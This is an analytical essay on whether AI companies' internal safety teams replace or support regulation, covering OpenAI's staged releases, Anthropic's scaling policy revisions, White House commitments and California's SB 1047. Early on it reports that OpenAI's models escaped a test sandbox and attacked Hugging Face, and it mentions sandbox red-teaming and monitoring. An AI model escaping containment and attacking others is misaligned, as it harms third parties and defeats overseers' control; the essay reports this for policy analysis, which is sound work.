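# Do AI companies' internal safety teams replace or support safety regulation?

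## What the question is and how the answers differ

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ people to assess and reduce the risks of their models. These internal safety teams test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and design safeguards for models that the public can use. Legislators in the United States and Europe have debated, and in some places passed, mandates, which are safety requirements that a law imposes and a public authority can enforce. People disagree about how the teams and the mandates affect each other.

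People who argue about this question tend to conflate three claims. The first is that safety teams make mandates unnecessary, because the companies already do what a sensible law would require. The second is that safety teams make mandates workable, because a law about AI risk needs people inside the companies who can carry it out. The third is that the teams change the odds of a mandate passing, by either reassuring or alarming legislators. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. They can also consistently think that no AI safety law could function without internal teams and that the teams' good reputation keeps such laws from passing.

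### What safety teams do, and who can overrule them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, organise their safety work in different ways, but the main parts are much the same. Staff test models' capabilities to learn whether they could do serious damage. They build safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that flag suspicious behaviour. They write and apply a safety framework, which is the company's policy on which risks it tests for, which results count as dangerous and how it responds to them. When something goes wrong, they investigate and repair the safeguards.

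OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post by the developer of ChatGPT, describes how the company releases models in stages. OpenAI first trains and tests a model in sandboxes, closed computing environments without live internet access. Employees then use the model for practical work before the company releases it more widely. A model needs a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models attack the sandboxes to test whether they are secure. It had reason to do this, because in July 2026 its own models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI rebuilt much of its research infrastructure afterwards. It has since held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because there was not enough time to meet the company's safety standards.

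All of these people are employees, and the company decides what to do with their findings. OpenAI's post mentions a Safety Advisory Group, which "may" review a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may oversee it. Neither is a public authority. The company also writes the rules that its team applies. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its safety framework after its Astra model came near the threshold for critical cyber capability. OpenAI could choose to tighten or loosen the framework.

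A company can also reorganize its safety team or dismiss its members. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for biological and cyber risk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then published an open letter on monitoring advanced models and protecting open discussion of safety. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that they had broken its policies on sensitive information and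 that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the researchers were assessing the models of a company that could dismiss them at will.

### What a law can require

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort safety rules by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work. Prescriptive rules apply at the later two stages, where they specify either the equipment and steps a firm must use or the result it must reach. For AI, Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, give the example of a rule requiring a chatbot to respond to a request for self-harm instructions with information about a crisis hotline.

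Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. The law lets the firm choose its safeguards but requires it to identify its hazards, write a plan for controlling them, and usually also follow the plan and keep records. California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both lean toward this approach.

Disclosure rules make a firm publish or report information. Coglianese and Lazer count them as an elementary form of management-based regulation when the aim is to make managers notice a risk, but not when it is only to inform the public. Audit rules make a firm let an outside body check its claims. Firms can also invite such checks on their own terms, as OpenAI did in November 2026 when it signed agreements with four assessors. In thezvi's view, given in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, no one was forcing it to. Liability rules make a firm pay for harm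 it has caused. The prospect of paying gives the firm a reason to take care, though Coglianese and Lazer point out that liability alone is sometimes too weak, with pollution as the standard example.

Real laws mix these types. American meat regulators, for instance, set limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* and also make processors write their own hazard plans.

### Why lawmakers leave the planning to firms

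Rules about results work only if the regulator can measure results cheaply, and rules about equipment work only if firms are similar and their technology is stable. Coglianese and Lazer argue that where neither condition holds, firms know much more than the government about how their operations could go wrong, and the practical course is to make them use that knowledge.

Food safety is their main example. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which misses microbes, and laboratory results can arrive after the meat has shipped. So from 1996 the Department of Agriculture required each plant to map its own process, find the points where it could control contamination, set a limit at each point and record whether it kept to the limit. The system is called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP).

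Coglianese and Crum think AI is a more extreme case of the same sort of problem, because its uses vary enormously, models change quickly, and developers know things about their models that regulators do not. Their argument covers AI in general, from hiring software to self-driving cars, so it needs some adjusting for frontier developers, who are few and make rather similar products. But the original theory also counts change over time as a kind of variety, and frontier AI fits it well in that respect. Frontier AI also has the measurement problem, since nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a safeguard was good enough.

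How much law this requires depends on the firm's incentives, which Coglianese and Lazer model in two steps. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost *Cp*, knowing only the payoff *E(M)* it expects from carrying out the plan. After planning, it learns the true payoff *M*, which may be negative, and decides whether to carry out the plan. The regulator can set a penalty *P1* for not planning and *P2* for planning but not carrying out the plan.

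If *E(M)* is greater than *Cp* and *M* is positive, the firm will plan and act even if both penalties are zero, so no mandate is necessary. If planning looks too expensive but *M* would turn out positive, the regulator needs only *P1*, since a firm that has been pushed to plan will then gain by acting. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals rests on this idea. It requires firms to make plans but not to carry them out, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had found. If *M* is negative, however, the firm won't carry out its plan unless *P2* is bigger than the loss. Coglianese and Lazer suspect that the most common case is the most demanding one, in which the firm gains neither by planning nor by acting and the regulator has to enforce both.

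If a regulator requires firms to act on what their planning reveals but doesn't require them to plan, they may stop planning. In their illustration, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a $1 million gain, so planning is worth $100,000 to it, before the cost of planning. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a hazard the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million to fix, planning is worth minus $100,000, and the firm stops doing it. Similarly, a law that required AI companies to act on whatever their safety teams found, without requiring them to look, would give them a reason to look less.

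The theory's record in practice is mixed. After HACCP came in, *Salmonella* in American meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, though these before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, of which 42 had incomplete hazard analyses. The review covered under 1% of plants, so the exact proportion may not generalise. The department had inspectors permanently on site who could tell whether a plant was following its plan, but they mostly lacked the training to judge the plan itself.

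Coglianese and Lazer describe other ways to fail. Firms can treat the plan as paperwork, falsify records, or leave out a hazard that is costly to fix and that an inspector would be unlikely to spot, even though the law relies on their expertise to reveal such hazards. Vague rules leave inspectors room to be lenient, while very detailed ones remove the flexibility the approach was meant to provide. Private auditors can supplement a small inspectorate, but they have a motive to be lenient when the firm picks and pays them.

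### The case for and against each claim

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, comes close to arguing that internal safety teams make mandates unnecessary. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes him saying he "would much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries". He was speaking of companies, not their safety teams, but those teams would make such boundaries credible. The case for his view is that developers understand their models best, can change a safeguard in days while a legislature takes years, and would suffer badly if they caused a disaster. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, *M* is positive, as it is for food processors, which have their own reasons to keep their food safe.

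A firm's interests only partly overlap with the public's. Safety measures take resources and time. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, and OpenAI itself says that its new requirements slow its releases. OpenAI accepted both, which is evidence that a company will sometimes act against its short-term interest. But it did so after a very public failure, and nothing obliges a competitor to follow. A good safety team at one company also does not address the risks from a company that has no team. Brookings rejects Schmidt's position, arguing that two decades of letting digital platforms regulate themselves brought privacy invasion and disinformation.

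Coglianese and Crum come closest to arguing that internal safety teams make legal mandates workable. They want the law to require AI firms' own managers and engineers to run a continuous system for finding and controlling risks, open to regulators and perhaps to outside auditors. Regulators would then not need to write a fixed rule for every model, which they could not do anyway. Coglianese and Crum suggest that outside review of a company's test plan might have prompted more night-time testing before a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

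The inspection record in meat plants counts against this. A regulator that relies on a firm's experts needs its own experts to check them, and if it has none, the mandate may produce little beyond documents. The law may also not depend on *voluntary* teams, since HACCP forced food firms to invest in staff and equipment. If a law can create the expertise it needs, AI companies' existing teams would make the law easier to implement, but it could work without them.

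The best evidence on whether voluntary action by companies weakens political support for regulation comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. They asked participants how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described a voluntary step by companies and asked again. Modest voluntary programmes lowered support for strict rules in all three groups, most of all when every company in the industry took part.

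In simulations that Malhotra (2019) reports, the side that wanted regulation dominated in 68% of cases when there was no self-regulation, 16% when the whole industry made a shallow commitment, and 4% when it made a deep one. A shallow commitment might be packaging with 30% recycled content, and a deep one 70%. Industry-wide participation therefore mattered more than the depth of the commitment, which gives firms a reason to regulate themselves. In the formal model of Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a firm that faces an active regulator does so to pre-empt public rules. Critics have long suspected that voluntary safety programmes in the chemical industry serve the same purpose.

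Voluntary safety work could also make a law more likely. When a company adopts a safeguard without being required to, it tells the public that a risk exists and shows legislators that the safeguard is feasible. Safety staff can also argue for a law themselves, and they know the models in a way few legislators do. Two experimental studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs found that corporate announcements could raise public support for a law requiring the practice, though the effect depended on people's politics. None of these experiments concerned AI, where the risks are less familiar than those of plastic packaging and there are far fewer companies. They make it plausible that voluntary safety work displaces regulation, by lowering a law's chance of passing or weakening the law that passes, but they don't measure how large this effect is for AI.

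### What displacement would cost

How much displacement matters depends on how teams and mandates combine. Two measures are complements if each adds more when the other is present, and substitutes if each adds less. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Harm prevented, out of 100 | Case A | Case B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety team alone | 30 | 50 |
| Mandate alone | 10 | 50 |
| Both | 65 | 60 |
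| Added by the mandate beside a team | 35 | 10 |

In case A, the mandate prevents 10 points of harm by itself and adds 35 when the company already has a safety team, so the two are complements. This could happen if inspectors could do little without the company's test results, and managers overruled the company's testers unless a law backed them. In case B, the mandate prevents 50 points by itself but adds only 10 when there is already a team. The two are substitutes in this case because they would catch mostly the same problems.

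Now suppose that the team's presence reassures legislators and cuts the mandate's chance of passing from 60% to 30%. The expected loss is 30% of whatever the mandate would have added, or 10.5 points in case A and 3 points in case B. Displacement therefore does more harm where the two are complements, because the mandate would have added more. People who think that teams make mandates workable thus have more reason to worry about the politics.

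The public can still be better off with the team, even if it makes a mandate less likely. In case A, having no team and a 60% chance of a mandate prevents 6 points of harm on average, while having the team and a 30% chance prevents 40.5. In case B the figures are 30 and 53. Displacement makes a team harmful on balance only if the team achieves little but reassures people anyway. Suppose a token team prevents 5 points, a mandate 50, and both together 55. The expected total is then 30 with no team, and 20 with the token team and the same fall in the mandate's chances. In Malhotra's simulations, shallow promises from a whole industry had most of the political effect of deep ones, which is some reason to take this possibility seriously.

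## Voluntary safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

A company that follows its own safety framework in effect regulates itself, so the framework is the part of an internal safety team's work that most resembles law. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one of the earliest frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It has revised the policy many times and rewrote it completely in February 2026, and these changes are evidence of how firmly a company's own rules can bind it.

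### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Level 2 covered the models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach level 3 if it made a deliberate catastrophe substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did. It would also reach level 3 if it completed half the tasks in a test of whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

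The policy consisted of if-then commitments that tied each level to a set of safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and a foreign state could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone used the model, leading experts had to spend dozens of hours on each type of threat trying to get the model to help cause a catastrophe, and fail. Anthropic also committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

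This pledge did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Anthropic called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British support for such policies.

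A pause only helps if the tests give warning in time. Anthropic measured training in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. It would test a model after every fourfold increase, and it aimed for the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In a hypothetical case where danger begins at 60 units, the tests should trigger at 10. A model tested at 9 units would not trigger them, but its next test would come at 36, so the company could still stop before 60.

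If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, staff had to halt training and determine whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, they could write a better one and resume training after the policy was formally updated. If the danger was real, training stayed halted until the safeguards were ready. If a model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down its weights and senior executives would consider deleting them.

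The policy also had gaps. Anthropic had not defined level 4, and only promised to do so before training a level 3 model. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. The company reserved the right to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A member of staff was responsible for carrying out the policy and reported to the board and the trust each quarter. No public authority could penalise the company for breaking or rewriting the policy.

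### The dispute of 2023

The idea came largely from ARC Evals' *Responsible scaling practices*. ARC Evals, an organisation that tested models for dangerous abilities and advised Anthropic, wanted each developer to state what level of capability it could handle safely and under what conditions it would stop. The idea's main supporters did not offer it as an alternative to law. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) thought good policies could reduce risk dramatically but voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation.

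In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if everyone shared his view of the risks, governments would impose a global pause on making AI more capable. He favoured company policies because most people did not share his view. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away will not agree to stop now, but might well agree that a company should stop if its model turns out to be dangerous. Once enough people accepted that principle, he expected good regulation to be easier to pass. Companies would also have made a first attempt at the rules and found some of their flaws. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

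Karnofsky saw that governments might consider these policies sufficient and hold back from regulating, or simply copy them into law. He thought the risk was fairly low and worth taking. He expected legislators to treat the industry's standard as a minimum if strict rules had strong political support, and he thought a standard that included pauses would be much better than nothing if they had little. This argument treats political support as fixed, but in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programmes lowered support for strict rules, so an industry standard could help to weaken that support.

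Hubinger (2023), an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, described a path to law in *RSPs are pauses done right*. Companies would first commit to stop at particular capability levels, and governments would then base binding rules on those commitments. He thought governments were good at handling industries where most firms had accepted a standard and a few were moving ahead without it. He also thought that a demand for a pause gave governments little to enact unless it included conditions for ending the pause.

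Hubinger's plan relied on a scientific advance that had not happened yet. Researchers could test whether a model was able to do something dangerous, but they had no reliable test of whether it would try. He hoped that by the time this mattered, researchers would understand models well enough to check, and that governments would make the check mandatory. If researchers could not do this in time, companies would have to stop and put their effort into the science.

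Commenters on Hubinger's post worried that policymakers would come away with too good an impression. One feared that governments would mistake inadequate policies for adequate ones, which would be worse than having policies that were plainly inadequate. Hubinger said he shared the worry and saw it as a reason to campaign for better policies from both companies and governments.

A more technical objection came from a critic who had worked on AI standards and studied safety rules in nuclear power and other dangerous industries. In those industries, a firm first decides how much risk is acceptable, then searches systematically for hazards and reduces the total risk until it is below the limit. American reactor designs, for instance, must keep the calculated chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. Anthropic had given no such figure. It said a level 3 model was "unlikely" to be able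 to survive on its own in the outside world, but "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, so nobody could tell after an accident whether the company had been careless or unlucky.

The critic also attacked the emergency exception, which would allow a company to keep going because someone worse might get there first. He argued that every AI company could persuade itself that it was the responsible one. Supporters had said that early policies would become more ambitious over time. He saw no evidence of any industry doing this within a few years, and did not expect AI companies to do it unless governments intervened. Others added that a company deciding by itself when to pause would face the same competitive pressure that was driving it to scale up.

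### Changes before version 3.0

The pledge lasted two and a half years, at least in its general form. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* both open by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. But the 2025 version added a clause, which a commenter later quoted under Hubinger's post. Under this clause, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold and that developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. The 2023 footnote had ruled out this reasoning.

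Many of the other changes were technical. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. It moved from testing every three months to every six, since the shorter interval had led staff to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. It also decided that the self-copying abilities in its original threshold did not by themselves require level 3 safeguards, so reaching that threshold would instead lead to further investigation.

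Two changes in 2025 are harder to classify. In March, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each level before building models of the level below, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct groups. In May, it decided that level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It reasoned that someone seeking a biological weapon was more likely to get help by bypassing a public model's safeguards than by stealing a model. It activated its level 3 safeguards the same month.

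Both explanations are plausible, but the changes also spared Anthropic two obligations around the time it would have had to meet them. One commenter in 2023 was content with the original policy mainly because it committed Anthropic to writing level 4 criteria and a safety argument later. When Anthropic replaced the policy in 2026, it acknowledged that the higher levels were still largely undefined.

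### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The two are nearly the same for models that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic will keep or improve its existing safeguards for these models, and expects those safeguards to meet the standard it recommends to the industry.

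Anthropic's recommendations for AI developers and its own plans differ more as models become more dangerous. For a model that could do the work of a large team of top researchers, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced teams backed by the most powerful states could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, search the logs for signs of trouble, and publish what it finds. It writes that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

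Anthropic now promises to delay its work for safety reasons in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, this means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

Anthropic has promised to delay in two situations. The first is when it has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until it has contained the risk as well as they have. It has not promised to delay if several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless. It also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which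 situation it is in.

Anthropic also added new duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company must publish their opinion of it. The company also sets public safety goals, though it calls these "not hard commitments". Staff may report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation.

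The chief executive and the staff member in charge of the policy still decide whether the safeguards are good enough. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must approve it too. The changelog in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions since February.

### Anthropic's reasons

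The company's main reason is a collective action problem. Total risk depends on all developers, so if a careful one stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic writes that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the pledge before a competitor had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

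In a post accompanying the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appeared before such studies finished. It introduced the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for persuading others to act.

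The politics had not gone as the company hoped either. Governments were prioritising competitiveness and growth, and discussion of safety had made little progress at the US federal level. Some safeguards for the higher levels also looked impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the world's most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

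Anthropic also described what had worked. It said the level 3 requirements had pushed it to build better classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers) at a reasonable cost. It added that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy.

### What became of the predictions

Governments built on company policies, as Hubinger and Karnofsky had hoped. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all call for frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic says the principles behind voluntary frameworks helped inform all three. It has an interest in saying so, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, also describes the frameworks as a foundation for these rules. This is good evidence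 that safety staff can supply material for a law.

The companies did not make a lasting commitment to pause. Hubinger had expected governments to take over that commitment before the companies' resolve was seriously tested, but Anthropic withdrew its version before governments did so. A commenter returning to Hubinger's post years later wrote that it had confused a voluntary promise with a regulation, and that the world had got the promise but not really the regulation, except perhaps in the EU Code. Another commenter thought the post's title was wrong about voluntary policies but could be roughly right about policies imposed by international regulation.

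The first of these commenters also quotes Karnofsky as saying "That was never the intent" on a later podcast, about the idea that such policies were a promise to pause regardless of what others did. This does not fit the text Anthropic published in September 2023, in which the company committed to pause and rejected the excuse that others were doing worse. It may be true of Karnofsky's own hopes, since his 2023 post presented the policies as a route to consensus and regulation.

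The critics had predicted that competition would put pressure on a company acting alone to drop a burdensome promise, and Anthropic gives much the same explanation for dropping its own. The argument that others will go ahead anyway justified an emergency exception in the 2023 policy, and by 2026 it was the main reason for the policy's new structure. Version 3.0 also includes two of the changes that the critic from the standards world had asked for. He wanted companies to say publicly which measures would be enough if everyone took them, and to promise to take those measures if their competitors did.

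The evidence on whether voluntary frameworks displaced regulation is less clear. Karnofsky had worried that governments might just write company policies into law, and laws that require companies to publish their frameworks are closer to that than to the much stricter rules he wanted. But nobody can observe what legislators would have done if the companies had promised nothing. Anthropic blames the slow progress on a political turn towards growth, which could have happened without the companies' promises.

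### Promises to the White House

Anthropic is only one company, and by reputation an unusually safety-minded one, but 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included having people inside and outside the company attack its models to find flaws, protecting model weights, reporting publicly on safety and empowering trust and safety teams. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, so both they and the White House presented them as an interim step toward law.

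In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. For each indicator, a company scored a point if those publications gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

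The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These figures measure disclosure more directly than conduct. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some of the firms that scored zero on protecting model weights largely do not develop their own models, so the promise hardly applied to them. The method can also be too generous. A company can publicly describe how it supports its safety team, but outsiders cannot tell whether managers listen to that team. The scores also cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise,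 since it might have taken the same steps anyway.

Even so, about 18 months after the first signatures, an outsider could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more precise, apply to the right companies and let the public verify them. A statute would normally have to settle the same matters, because a regulator cannot enforce a duty without knowing what it is, who owes it and what counts as a breach. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, were also voluntary, and voluntary measures carry no penalty for a company that falls short.

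### Did competition defeat the pledge, or did flexibility correct it?

One reading of version 3.0 is that competition leads companies to abandon promises they make alone, so the promises have to become law. Anthropic's conduct fits this reading, and Coglianese and Lazer's model would predict it. The company carried out its level 3 plan, which was within its means, but dropped the general pledge when it foresaw a need for safeguards it could not provide alone and a pause that might put it behind competitors. It faced no legal penalty for doing so. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion, writing that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and judged their safety arguments, possibly through national regulation.

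The other reading is that Anthropic learned from experience, and that a law would have made an early mistake permanent. The 2024 revisions are the best evidence for this. If a legislature had copied the first policy into a statute, developers would have had to test every three months, keep a sixfold buffer and treat early signs of self-copying as grounds for much stronger safeguards. Within 13 months of writing these rules, Anthropic considered all of them flawed. A regulator would also have had trouble with the blurred thresholds, because a legal duty to act when a model becomes dangerous does not make it easier to determine whether a model is dangerous.

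But the pause pledge was a different sort of rule from the sixfold buffer. Anthropic gave up its promise to make a strong case for safety even when other developers did not, though it still recommends that every developer make one. A law that bound all the developers in a market would remove most of the difficulty of meeting that standard alone, and it could still let companies choose their tests, as management-based regulation does. The case for flexibility therefore mostly concerns how to write the law, and it gives little support to the idea that company policies can replace regulation.

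Law has limits here too. A national law does not bind developers in other countries, and a government may hesitate, as Anthropic did, because it fears falling behind. For these reasons, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules. Governments can also repeal their own rules. Wang and colleagues point out that the federal government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which had placed mandatory requirements on developers, while the voluntary commitments from the same year were never undone.

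A company may also promise less if others can enforce its promises. Anthropic could make an ambitious pledge in 2023 partly because it was free to withdraw it. If a regulator had been able to enforce the pledge, Anthropic's lawyers would probably have wanted a more cautious one, and other companies would have had a less demanding example to follow.

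## California's SB 1047 and the employees who backed it

In 2024 California's legislature tried to turn promises like these into duties a public authority could enforce. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February. Both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. OpenAI opposed the bill while some of its current and former staff campaigned for it, so the dispute helps show how a company's view of a safety law can differ from that of its own experts.

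### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered models made by training one of these further, if that training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation.

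The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before training a model, the bill required a developer to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test the model and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed the protocol. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy and put senior staff in charge of compliance. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

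The bill was mostly management-based regulation, because each company would write its own protocol. It also required each company to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would assess, among other things, whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real power. The company would choose and pay the auditor, with the usual risk of leniency, but the state would write the audit rules.

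The state's Attorney General could sue a company that broke the law. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. For a model with $100 million of training compute, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. The penalty for failing to plan was light, because a company that neglected its protocol but endangered nobody risked a court order rather than this fine.

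Under SB 1047, a court could have compared a company's safety protocol with those of companies that had similarly powerful models to decide whether it had taken reasonable care. A strong safety team at one company would therefore have raised the legal standard for the others, which makes safety teams and the mandate complements. But the standard could also have fallen if the whole industry had loosened its policies.

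The bill also protected whistleblowers. A developer could not stop employees from reporting a violation to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. The protection covered contractors, and it applied to warnings about dangerous models even if the company had broken no law. Companies also had to let staff raise concerns internally and anonymously.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

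Current and former employees of frontier AI companies had asked for something like this in June 2024, in an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They listed risks ranging from misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction, and called on companies to commit to principles of openness. They believed that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. They were thus rejecting the idea that internal arrangements make mandates unnecessary.

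The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of SB 1047 that month with a long quotation from the employees' letter, which it used as a reason not to rely on the companies. It presented the bill as a way to strengthen companies' weak obligations to share what they knew. The committee also judged that the requirements were not onerous, partly because they resembled "procedures these developers already claim to implement", and so treated the companies' own safety work as evidence that a mandate was feasible.

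### Anthropic's letters and the August amendments

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee in July that it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made all the changes it proposed. It agreed that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It had applied its Responsible Scaling Policy to two major product launches and found the policy effective and a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a covered model. The protocols in the bill were broadly similar to this policy, so Anthropic saw no difficulty in requiring every developer to have one.

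The same experience made Anthropic wary of letting the state decide what a protocol should contain. Its leaders had spent months on their policy, and the first product launch still revealed many ambiguities in it. They feared that officials who had never built frontier models would lock the industry into poor practices. Anthropic wanted the state to make companies publish a protocol and be honest about it, and to intervene before harm occurred only if a catastrophe was imminent. Under its proposal, a company would share liability for a catastrophe if a weak protocol had contributed to it.

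Anthropic's later revisions to its policy support its worry about fixed technical rules. But its alternative relied heavily on liability, and a company may be unable to pay the damages from a catastrophe that kills thousands of people.

Wiener amended the bill in August and, as the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported, said that he had taken Anthropic's concerns into account. The results were mixed:

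| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Yes, though another agency took over some of its powers |
| Remove criminal penalties | Yes |
| Make the quality of a company's protocol a factor in liability | Yes |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing | Yes |
| Limit enforcement before any harm | Partly: narrower fines, but court orders still possible |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | No |
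| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No: still 72 hours |
| Protect only direct employees who report problems | No: contractors too |

Fortune (2024) reported that the amendments removed a proposed state regulator. They did remove the Frontier Model Division, but the final bill still created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, whose approval was required for changes to the thresholds.

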